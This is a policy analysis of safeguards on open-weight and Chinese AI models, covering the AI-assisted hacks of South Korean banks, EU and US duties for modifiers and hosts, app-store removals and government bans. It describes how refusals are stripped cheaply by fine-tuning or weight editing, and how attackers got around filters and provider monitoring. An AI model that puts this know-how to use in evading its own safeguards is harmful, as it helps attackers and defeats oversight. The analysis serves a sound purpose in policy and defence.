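These tests cannot show whether a model's safeguards are weak because it is Chinese or because its weights are public. In CAISI's safeguard tests, every American model was closed and had its filters on, while every Chinese model was open-weight and had no filters. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, which suggests that a developer's training choices also matter.

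A fairer comparison would include American open-weight models and Chinese models with their developers' filters. OpenAI provided some evidence on American open-weight models in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers retrained a copy to be as useful as possible for biological threats and hacking, as a malicious user might. The retrained copy was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. OpenAI therefore justified the release mainly by the model's limited abilities rather than its refusals, which it assumed an attacker could remove.

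Some safeguards in biology may hold up better after a model is published. In 2025, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI removed text about biological threats from a small model's training data. The model resisted extensive retraining on such material, because it had much more to learn than a model that knows the material but refuses to share it. However, it could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The method would be harder to apply to hacking, because a model that is good at ordinary programming already has many of the necessary skills.

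An American open-weight model therefore has the same main weakness as a Chinese one, because people can alter it and its developer cannot monitor them. The developer's country matters more for what the developer does before release and which government can require it to do more.

### The breaches of South Korean financial companies

Between late September and early October 2026, someone used AI tools to break into a series of South Korean financial companies. An early count included seven institutions and at least 68,000 people whose data was exposed (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies affecting about 100,000 people (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). Shinhan Bank had the most affected customers, about 25,000 according to the bank,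 compared with 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source program for testing network security that a Chinese engineer released that year. ARTEX connects to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek but is not itself a model, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

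Here ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, through Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can run other companies' models. How much Anthropic's own models contributed is less clear. Claims Journal reports that the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, but Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that the model behind some Claude Code sessions was unknown.

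Investigators have not confirmed who was responsible. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, and police were still considering whether a group was involved.

In this documented case, the attacker misused models from developers largely outside the rules, but also used a model from xAI, which has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Blanco reports that the day before CrowdStrike published its findings, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. CrowdStrike then named GLM-5.3 as one of the attacker's supporting models, although that doesn't show that the attacks depended on it.

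The publication of DeepSeek's weights may not have mattered much either. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a company that resells access, not by running a private copy. If the reseller passed requests on to DeepSeek, DeepSeek could have monitored them, though it might have seen only the reseller's account. If the reseller ran its own copy, only the reseller could have stopped the attacker.

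### Whether safeguards would have stopped the attacks

When asked what AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do, Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, told Moon that it had done "all of it." This included finding flaws in websites and exploiting them through SQL injection, an old technique for tricking a site into running commands on its database. If no model had helped, this attacker might have failed.

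Refusing requests with an openly criminal purpose would probably not have been enough. Requests from a security-testing program can look like legitimate work, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 did not refuse such work in tests. Stricter filters might have blocked these requests, but they can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own breach.

The attacks also did not require the most capable model. V4.1-Flash belongs to DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper Flash line, and SQL injection is far simpler than the browser exploits in ExploitBench. If only GLM-5.3 had had stronger safeguards, the attacker could still have used DeepSeek's model, and rules limited to the most capable models might not have covered either one.

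Monitoring might have worked better. The attacker left session records on an open server, asked where to sell stolen data, and had a model write a résumé that may have contained real personal details. A company watching for abuse could have noticed someone this careless, though perhaps only after the first bank had lost data.

Better security at the banks would have helped whichever model the attacker used. Meyers blamed poor basic security, and the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the government's response had been inadequate "in some very basic areas". CrowdStrike sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the details of the attack support it. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker got in through supporting systems, including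 a loan inquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for bank staff. Meyers said banks that had tested only their central systems would have left systems like these exposed.

Earlier cases show how much a developer can do when it controls access. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Cyber Operation* (2025) that it had banned a group of Korean-language accounts that were using ChatGPT to develop malware. The accounts' activity overlapped with a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation that used Claude to automate much of its hacking. Qasim (2025) notes in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers still broke into a small number of organisations. Claude's safeguards had not prevented the misuse, but Anthropic could detect it and cut off the accounts.

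A banned user can move to an open-weight model, where the original developer cannot ban them. The records CrowdStrike recovered may show whether that happened in South Korea. The case would be direct evidence for the weakest-link argument if the attacker turned to DeepSeek or GLM-5.3 after another model refused, but much weaker evidence if the attacker chose them only for their price or quality.

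## Who answers for an open-weight model after release

Open weights often pass through several companies before they reach a user, and each company can add or remove safeguards. For example, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model, on Hugging Face, and the coding company Cursor retrained it to make Composer 2. Cursor confirmed Composer 2's origin only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot said that Cursor used K2.5 through the cloud host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

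The table shows who has a duty to prevent misuse at each step, assuming that the companies serve users in all these places.

| Step | EU | California and New York | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes K2.5 | No safety duties below 10^25 operations unless the Commission designates the model | None below 10^26 operations | None |
| Hugging Face stores the files | Must handle reports of illegal content | None | Probably has illegal-content duties |
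| Fireworks runs the model | No specific duty | None | None |
| Cursor retrains it | Possible, depending on compute | None below 10^26 operations | None |
| Cursor sells a product | Must guard against some sexual images if the product could make them | None | None for an ordinary coding tool |
| Someone runs a private copy | None | None | None |

Criminal law still applies at every step, but it punishes people for what they do with a model and does not require them to keep its safeguards.

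### The EU's one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Moonshot started from K2, which it had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and its model card for K2.5 says that it then added about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the two stages together took

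6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24

operations. A third of that is about 2 × 10^24, which a modifier would reach after training on about 10 trillion tokens.

Now suppose someone removes the model's refusals by training it on 10,000 sample answers of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through the set three times. That is 30 million tokens, or

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^7) ≈ 5.8 × 10^18

operations, about 1/340,000 of the threshold. Training on a billion tokens of hacking material would use about 1/10,000 of it. Some methods suppress refusals by editing the weights directly, with almost no training at all.

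At the rental prices used earlier for SB 1047, reaching the threshold for K2.5 would cost about $2.7 million. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars.

The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold and wants to spare businesses that adapt existing models. That makes sense for a company teaching a model about its products. But even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and standard tests often miss the change, as Özcan and colleagues point out. A company could therefore unknowingly sell a less safe version, and it would have no EU duty to check.

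The one-third figure is only an indicator. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission will judge significant changes case by case. The Commission could argue that someone who stripped the refusals from a systemic-risk model had significantly changed its risk, even if doing so took little compute. This argument is untested, and the Commission would first have to find the person.

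If a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer remains the provider. The Commission gives duties to large-scale modifiers because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how changes that large will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, and prepare for them before release.

The one-third threshold also rises in absolute terms as models grow, so modifiers can do more retraining without passing it. By the earlier estimates, a company could use more compute to retrain Kimi K3 than Moonshot used for all of K2 and still stay under the threshold.

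Cursor is one of the few companies that probably passed the EU compute threshold. eWeek reports that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the K2.5 base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original. For Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%. If Cursor offers these models in the EU, it is probably their provider and must document its changes, summarise the data it added and appoint an EU representative.

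Cursor may also have safety duties that Moonshot probably never had for K2.5. When a developer builds on existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights toward the new model's total. If K2.5 took 5.9 × 10^24 operations, the total is about 2.3 × 10^25 for Composer 2 and 3.9 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5, both above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Cursor could argue that a coding model is too specialised to count as general-purpose.

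### Modifiers and deployers under state law

In California and New York, a company that only fine-tunes or deploys another developer's model has no duties unless it is a frontier developer itself. By the estimate above, even Composer 2.5 reaches only about two-fifths of the states' threshold.

Two companies that train a model in turn can also both escape responsibility for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company used that much compute. California's text, as AGORA reproduces it, includes both the original training and later changes in its definition of a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer by how much compute "the person" used. A court would have to decide whether the first company's compute counts toward the second's total.

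Both states require a transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* asks whether this includes versions modified by an outsider, whom the original developer may be unable to identify. The more natural reading is that a developer must report only on versions it deploys itself.

SB 53 does not make the original developer liable for what others do with its model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse.

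Hosting a model counts as deploying it under both states' acts, but only frontier developers have duties when they deploy a model. Google, for example, trains frontier models and also offers other companies' models through its cloud. Read literally, the acts would require Google to publish a report before offering another developer's new frontier model, but a host that trains no models could offer the same model without a report.

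New York's penalty clause is broader than the duties it enforces. The text published by the New York State Senate allows a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required disclosure. The act never defines that term. Only large frontier developers have to file a disclosure, so the state would struggle to fine anyone else, such as a cloud host or a bank, even though the clause might seem to cover them when read alone.

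### Repositories and takedowns

Hugging Face is a hosting service under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It is not liable for illegal material that users upload unless it knows about the material and fails to act promptly. It must let people report such material, but it doesn't have to check every upload.

The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, in itself or in relation to an activity. An image model that someone has trained to produce child sexual abuse material would probably qualify, but weak refusals alone do not make a general-purpose model illegal.

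Kimi K3 would be a harder case if Moonshot had not met its safety duties under the AI Act. Someone could report the weights to Hugging Face as illegal, but a report counts as giving the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Hugging Face cannot see Moonshot's internal risk assessments, so an allegation would probably not be enough. A Commission decision against Moonshot would be much stronger evidence. The Commission's power under the AI Act to order a model's withdrawal is directed at the provider, not the repository.

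In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields online services, including repositories, from most civil claims over material their users upload. It does not cover copyright claims, so hosts usually remove files after a valid copyright complaint.

Repositories can also remove models under their own policies. In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which produced racist abuse. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained the model on posts from 4chan's politics board. In May 2025, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

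Developers sometimes remove models themselves. In August 2024, the American company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, but other users had kept the weights and uploaded them again. Meta had a similar problem in 2023, when the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked. GitHub, a code-sharing site, removed a program for downloading them after Meta filed a copyright complaint, but the weights continued to circulate.

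None of these removals was about help with weapons or hacking. Hugging Face hosts many models whose uploaders advertise them as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone has modified them to stop refusing requests. A stricter policy would make such models harder to find, but Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, Alibaba's repository. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that people also share weights by torrent, which needs no central host.

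A milder option is to check who downloads a model. The Commission's guidelines let developers verify users and keep the open-source exemption, provided the checks are reasonable and do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Verification might deter casual misuse and help investigators, but one verified user could pass copies to anyone else.

### Cloud hosts and finished products

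A host that runs a model for customers can do more to prevent misuse than a repository can, because it handles their requests. It can screen questions and answers, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Ansari notes that these controls can still work after fine-tuning has removed the safeguards inside a model. None of the laws discussed here specifically requires Fireworks to use such controls against hacking or weapons development.

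The EU has recently placed one misuse duty on companies that sell products. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amendment bans the sale of AI systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent them from creating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty has no compute threshold, so a small company that builds an image app on downloaded weights must add safeguards even if the original developer did not. The EU could write a similar rule for hacking, but it would be harder to apply because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender.

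A person running a private copy has no comparable duty. The model's licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer has to discover violations and enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### The proposal to make American hosts liable

The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, according to a source cited in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026). Officials who worried that regulation would hold back innovation blocked the order, along with several other proposed restrictions. Some of those officials had left by July, and the release of Kimi K3 had renewed interest in a ban.

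Tom's Hardware says officials had drafted the order, but Axios reports only that they considered it. Without a published text, it is unclear what a host would have had to guarantee. Liability for a breach might cover only harm to the host's own customers, for example if a hidden flaw in the model exposed their data. In that case, the host would not be liable if a customer used the model to attack a hospital.

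Hosts would probably have stopped offering Chinese models if they had been liable for any serious harm the models caused. Suppose a host earns $2 million a year from these models and faces a 1% annual chance of a $500 million claim. Its expected annual loss is $5 million, more than twice what it earns. A large cloud company might insure against the claim or pay it, but a small one could go bankrupt.

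### The case for and against duties on hosts

Hosts are easier to regulate than developers abroad or anonymous users. American and European hosts have offices, bank accounts and customers within regulators' reach. There are also far fewer hosts than users, and the largest models need expensive hardware that most people rent. Ansari cites researchers who argue that cloud companies could check customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules.

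The attacks on South Korean financial companies support this argument. The attacker probably used a reseller. If that reseller ran its own copy of DeepSeek's model, a duty to monitor for abuse might have led it to close the attacker's account, provided a government could enforce that duty against it.

But an attacker can avoid a monitored service by renting only the hardware. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, which take up about 520 gigabytes at half a byte each and fit on eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips cost $16 an hour at the earlier rental price of $2 per chip. The company renting them out may know who the customer is, but it does not normally see the requests. An attacker with enough money could buy the hardware instead and run the model offline.

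Rules that apply only to Chinese models would be hard to enforce after companies had modified or combined the models. Cursor's users discovered Composer 2's origin by chance, and a host might not recognise a renamed model. A duty based on what a model can do would avoid this problem and also cover American open-weight models, which people can alter just as easily.

Monitoring also has drawbacks for honest customers. Ansari notes that inspecting individual requests intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training runs does. Reviewing the huge number of automated requests that hosts receive would also be expensive, particularly for small companies. If only the biggest cloud companies could afford it, customers would have less choice.

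Strict filters could also block defenders, as Hugging Face found after its own breach. A host could give verified security teams a less restricted service, but it would need staff to verify teams quickly, since a company under attack cannot wait days for approval.

Requiring hosts to identify customers and respond to signs of serious abuse seems more workable than requiring them to guarantee that a model is secure. Hosts can take these steps for any model they run, wherever it comes from, but they cannot honestly guarantee security because nobody can test a model against every possible misuse. Legislators could exempt small hosts or give them simpler duties, though an attacker might then choose one of those hosts.

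## Blocking orders, app-store removals and bans on government use

A government that cannot make a foreign developer add safeguards can try to limit who uses the developer's models. Since January 2025, several governments have restricted the use of DeepSeek, mostly out of concern about privacy or espionage rather than misuse.

### Italy's order and South Korea's suspension

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected. The company's app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores the next day. On 30 January the authority rejected DeepSeek's claim that European law did not apply to it and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

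The order was based on the GDPR, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. A company with its main European office in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority, as Meta does to Ireland's. DeepSeek had no European office, so any national authority could act against it without waiting for the others.

The order applied to DeepSeek and did not require internet providers to block anything. Italians could still open the chatbot in a browser, and people who already had the app could keep it. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false, which suggests that Italians were still using the service.

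DeepSeek cooperated with the competition authority. In January 2026 the authority closed the case after the company made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission advised DeepSeek to suspend its app while it fixed its privacy practices, and DeepSeek agreed. From 15 February 2025, new users could not download the app, but existing users kept access and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a cloud company owned by ByteDance.

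DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after it left. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, changed its service to regain a foreign market, and the Korean regulator did not need to collect a fine.

None of the Korean changes made the model harder to misuse, and they applied only to the service that DeepSeek runs. When Italy issued its order, anyone could already download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, and Microsoft had begun offering R1 on its own cloud the day before.

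An order that moves people from DeepSeek's app to the model's weights can protect their data while removing safeguards against misuse. A copy on Microsoft's servers or a user's own computer need not send any data to China, but DeepSeek cannot filter requests to a private copy or close the user's account.

### How much the blocks reduced use

A simple comparison of DeepSeek's use in South Korea before and after the app's suspension would exaggerate the suspension's effect, because use was already falling. Mobile Index, a Korean service that tracks app use, counted about 192,000 daily users on 28 January 2025 and about 75,000 a week later, before the suspension began.

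An earlier Italian case offers better evidence. In March 2023 the same privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass blocks rose at the same time.

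The recovery suggests that many programmers got around the block or switched to another tool within days. Someone planning a cyberattack probably has at least as much technical skill as a programmer doing ordinary work, and more reason to persist.

### The blocks on Grok

Governments have rarely blocked an AI service because of misuse, but in January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok over the sexualised images that also led Ofcom to investigate X. Malaysia restored access within two weeks, after X added safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X promised further measures.

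Britain and other governments were pressing X over the same images, so it is impossible to say how much the two blocks contributed. Despite the safeguards, Grok produced sexualised images when Reuters reporters tested it in early February and told it that the people pictured had not consented.

Even so, the blocks were aimed at misuse, and the company responded to them. X could change Grok for every user at once because the model ran on servers that Musk's companies controlled. If the image generator's weights had been published, the restrictions would have applied only to xAI's own service.

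### The Berlin notice to Apple and Google

Governments can also act through Apple and Google, which control most app downloads. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending users' data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to both companies as illegal content.

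Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including app stores, to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The store must assess the report carefully and tell the sender what it decided. Kamp argued that the app was illegal because it transferred personal data to China without protection equivalent to the EU's, contrary to the GDPR.

A notice is weaker than an order, so Apple and Google had to consider Kamp's report but could disagree with it. As with reports to Hugging Face, a store risks liability only if the illegality is plain from the report. A regulator's reasoned finding is more persuasive than a customer's complaint, but it is hard to determine whether Chinese law adequately protects German data.

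Google said it was reviewing the notice. Neither company appears to have announced a decision since, and the notice did not lead to a prompt removal.

The European Commission could use the same route against an app whose developer ignored the AI Act's safety duties. But removing the app would again leave the website and the model weights available.

### The stores' own rules

Apple and Google also remove apps that break their own rules, and can do so without a regulator. Google's policy for Android apps requires developers to prevent their AI from producing prohibited content and to let users report offensive output inside the app. Its examples of violations include generating nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and malicious code.

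In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American campaign group, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could digitally undress people in photographs. The apps had more than 700 million downloads in total. After the group contacted the companies, Apple removed 28 apps and Google suspended several.

The stores removed these apps regardless of where the developers were based or how much compute they had used, so stores can act against small developers that the frontier laws miss. But rules against such apps had not kept them out, and the stores acted only after an outside group had found them.

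Apple and Google treated Grok more leniently than the undressing apps. On 9 January, three US senators asked them to remove Grok and X until their developers had dealt with the sexualised images, but both apps stayed available. X is much more popular than any of the undressing apps, and removing it would have affected hundreds of millions of people who had not misused it.

Store rules also work best when an app has an obviously harmful purpose. A reviewer can recognise an app that advertises undressing people, but will find it much harder to tell whether a general-purpose chatbot would help a persistent user write an exploit.

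### The TikTok law as a model

The United States has a stronger way to remove an app. A 2024 law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. A company that broke the ban could owe $5,000 for every American who used the app as a result. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion.

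The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States the following evening but returned within a day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google kept it out of their stores until 13 February. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, found in late January that traffic to TikTok was only about 10% below its earlier level. Keeping the app out of the stores therefore did little to reduce use by people who already had it.

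The president can apply the law to other apps controlled from China, but it may not cover chatbots that converse with one person at a time. Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other products, it covers only companies with more than a million monthly users whose services let people see content made by other users.

Congress could write a version for AI models that covers repositories. If 10,000 Americans downloaded a banned model from Hugging Face, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, at $5,000 each. That would almost certainly persuade an American repository to remove the files. The penalty would not affect ModelScope or copies shared by torrent.

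Such a law would also be harder to defend in court. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because Congress was justifiably worried about China collecting data on Americans. A model running on an American's own computer sends no data to China, so the government would need a different reason, such as misuse. It would then have to explain why it banned Chinese weights but not American ones that people can alter just as easily.

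### Bans on government use

The most common response to DeepSeek has been to keep it off government computers. Taiwan and Australia did this within weeks of R1's release, and several South Korean ministries blocked the service. Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices.

The Czech government followed in July 2025, on the advice of its cybersecurity agency. The agency's warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation ran them on its own computers with no connection to the company. The exemption makes sense if the concern is data reaching China.

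The US Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the section that gave the Defense Secretary 30 days to remove from Pentagon systems any AI developed by DeepSeek, by its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, or by companies in which High-Flyer has at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use these models in their work for the Pentagon. Another section directs intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

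The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the Secretary only to consider excluding AI from other companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Unless the Secretary issues guidance, the law does not stop a contractor from using Qwen or Kimi. Some summaries describe the law as broader than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, for example, lists systems from those four countries among those the law prohibits.

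The law does not mention models derived from DeepSeek's, such as R1 1776, which Perplexity made by retraining R1. A contractor could argue that Perplexity developed R1 1776, and the Pentagon could reply that most of the model is still DeepSeek's work.

### The Senate's definition of a derivative model

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would settle that question. The text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) adds ten companies to the ban, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai's former name), Tencent and ByteDance. It would also require the Secretary to issue the guidance that the Secretary only has to consider under the 2025 law.

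The section extends the ban to derivative models, defined as those whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive "in whole or in material part" from another model. The definition lists fine-tuning, distillation, merging (combining the weights of several models) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

The table gives the probable effect on several models.

| Model | Connection with a Chinese developer | 2025 law | Senate bill |
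|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Developed by DeepSeek | Banned | Banned |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 | Unclear | Banned |
| Kimi K3 | Developed by Moonshot | Banned only if the Secretary issues guidance | Banned |
| Composer 2 | Cursor retrained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early training data | Allowed | Depends on what "material part" means |

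Unlike the EU's rule for modifiers, the Senate's definition has no compute threshold. Cursor's own training accounts for about 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, but the model would probably still count as a derivative because it started from Moonshot's weights. Omitting a threshold is sensible if the aim is to find hidden flaws, which could survive extensive retraining.

The bill would also treat a company that makes derivative models as a "covered" company. Read literally, this would let the Secretary exclude all AI from Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, including models not derived from Chinese ones, after deciding that it posed a security risk.

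Section 1652 would help the Pentagon apply the ban. Before winning or renewing a contract that involves AI, a contractor would have to submit a "bill of materials" listing each model's name, supplier, origin and lineage. The contractor would also have to describe the filters and other security controls around the model, and be able to supply an updated list within 48 hours.

None of this was law by mid-October 2026. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Cooper and Burke were then still comparing that version with the Senate committee's (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers have to agree on one text, so section 1651 could change or disappear.

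### Chinese models inside American companies

Bans on government use do not apply to private companies, many of which have adopted Chinese models. The House committees on homeland security and on China spent seven months investigating companies' use of these models and published their report on 20 November 2026, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap".

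DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had put 25 families of Chinese models to substantial use, which it defined as costing at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere's Composer 2 was the committees' example of a Chinese model inside a product with an American name.

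Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in the first 20 pages of the House committees' report that any of the three companies had broken the law. The committees also accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They worry more about dependence on Chinese AI, which they compare with equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment.

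The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash's estimates suggest that companies can replace most models much faster than carriers could replace radio masts. A company that already has the weights can also keep using them even if the developer raises its prices or Beijing restricts exports. Dependence is a greater problem for companies that need each new version.

The committees had stronger grounds for saying that models are difficult to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their use would not appear in the developers' sales figures. DoorDash's 25 model families could have cost as little as $125,000 in total to run, which is easy to overlook in the accounts of a company with more than $10 billion in revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee also pointed out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product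 without disclosing its origin.

An inspector who has the weights of both models can often recognise a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. But a company that buys access to a closed product never sees its weights. A distilled model is harder to detect because it has its own weights. A bill of materials is reliable only if each supplier knows and discloses where its model came from, and a supplier that bought a renamed model may give the wrong origin without knowing it.

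The difficulty grows with the number of copies. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository in the year before the report, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Automated systems may download the same model many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users. It still suggests that the bans on government use since early 2025 have not deterred private developers.

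### What the committees and agencies recommended

The committees made 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, with few exceptions, and another would bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also proposed regular testing of Chinese models and a standard for recording where models come from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the security analyst Mark Montgomery as saying that companies looking for low costs will always "ignore security and safety issues", and if he is right, advice alone will not change much.

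Federal agencies have so far mostly given advice. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies concluded that six leading developers had run large-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

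An advisory does not bind companies, and this finding concerns copying rather than misuse by customers. Copying is still connected to misuse, because a developer that trains on the answers of a closed American model can reproduce some of its abilities but does not acquire its filters and account checks.

The committees mainly propose that the United States develop better open-weight models. In the ranking they used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. In September Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

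American open-weight models could reduce dependence on China and leave companies less worried about hidden flaws. The committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. But a strong American open-weight model would not make misuse harder, and if it were better than the Chinese ones, attackers could download a more capable model.

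### What malicious users can still do

Blocking orders, app-store removals and government bans change what law-abiding people use. An Italian teenager, a Pentagon contractor or an Australian civil servant may stop using DeepSeek, but a criminal can still download the model's weights or use a service in another country.

Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees put the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $4,400, which cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A ban on government use does not prevent someone with the weights and that much money from doing this.

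The measures can still help potential victims. If a hospital or power company keeps an unreliable model out of its network, an attacker has one fewer weakness to exploit. A block on a popular chatbot can stop the casual misuse behind many sexual deepfakes. Both aims are reasonable, but they differ from keeping dangerous capabilities away from a determined attacker.

### Whether lost customers can make a developer add safeguards

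The South Korean and Grok cases suggest that a developer will change its service to keep or regain users, at least if the change is easy to make and the government says clearly what it wants. The same approach might work against misuse. A regulator could suspend a chatbot until the developer showed that it screened requests for help with weapons and monitored accounts for hacking.

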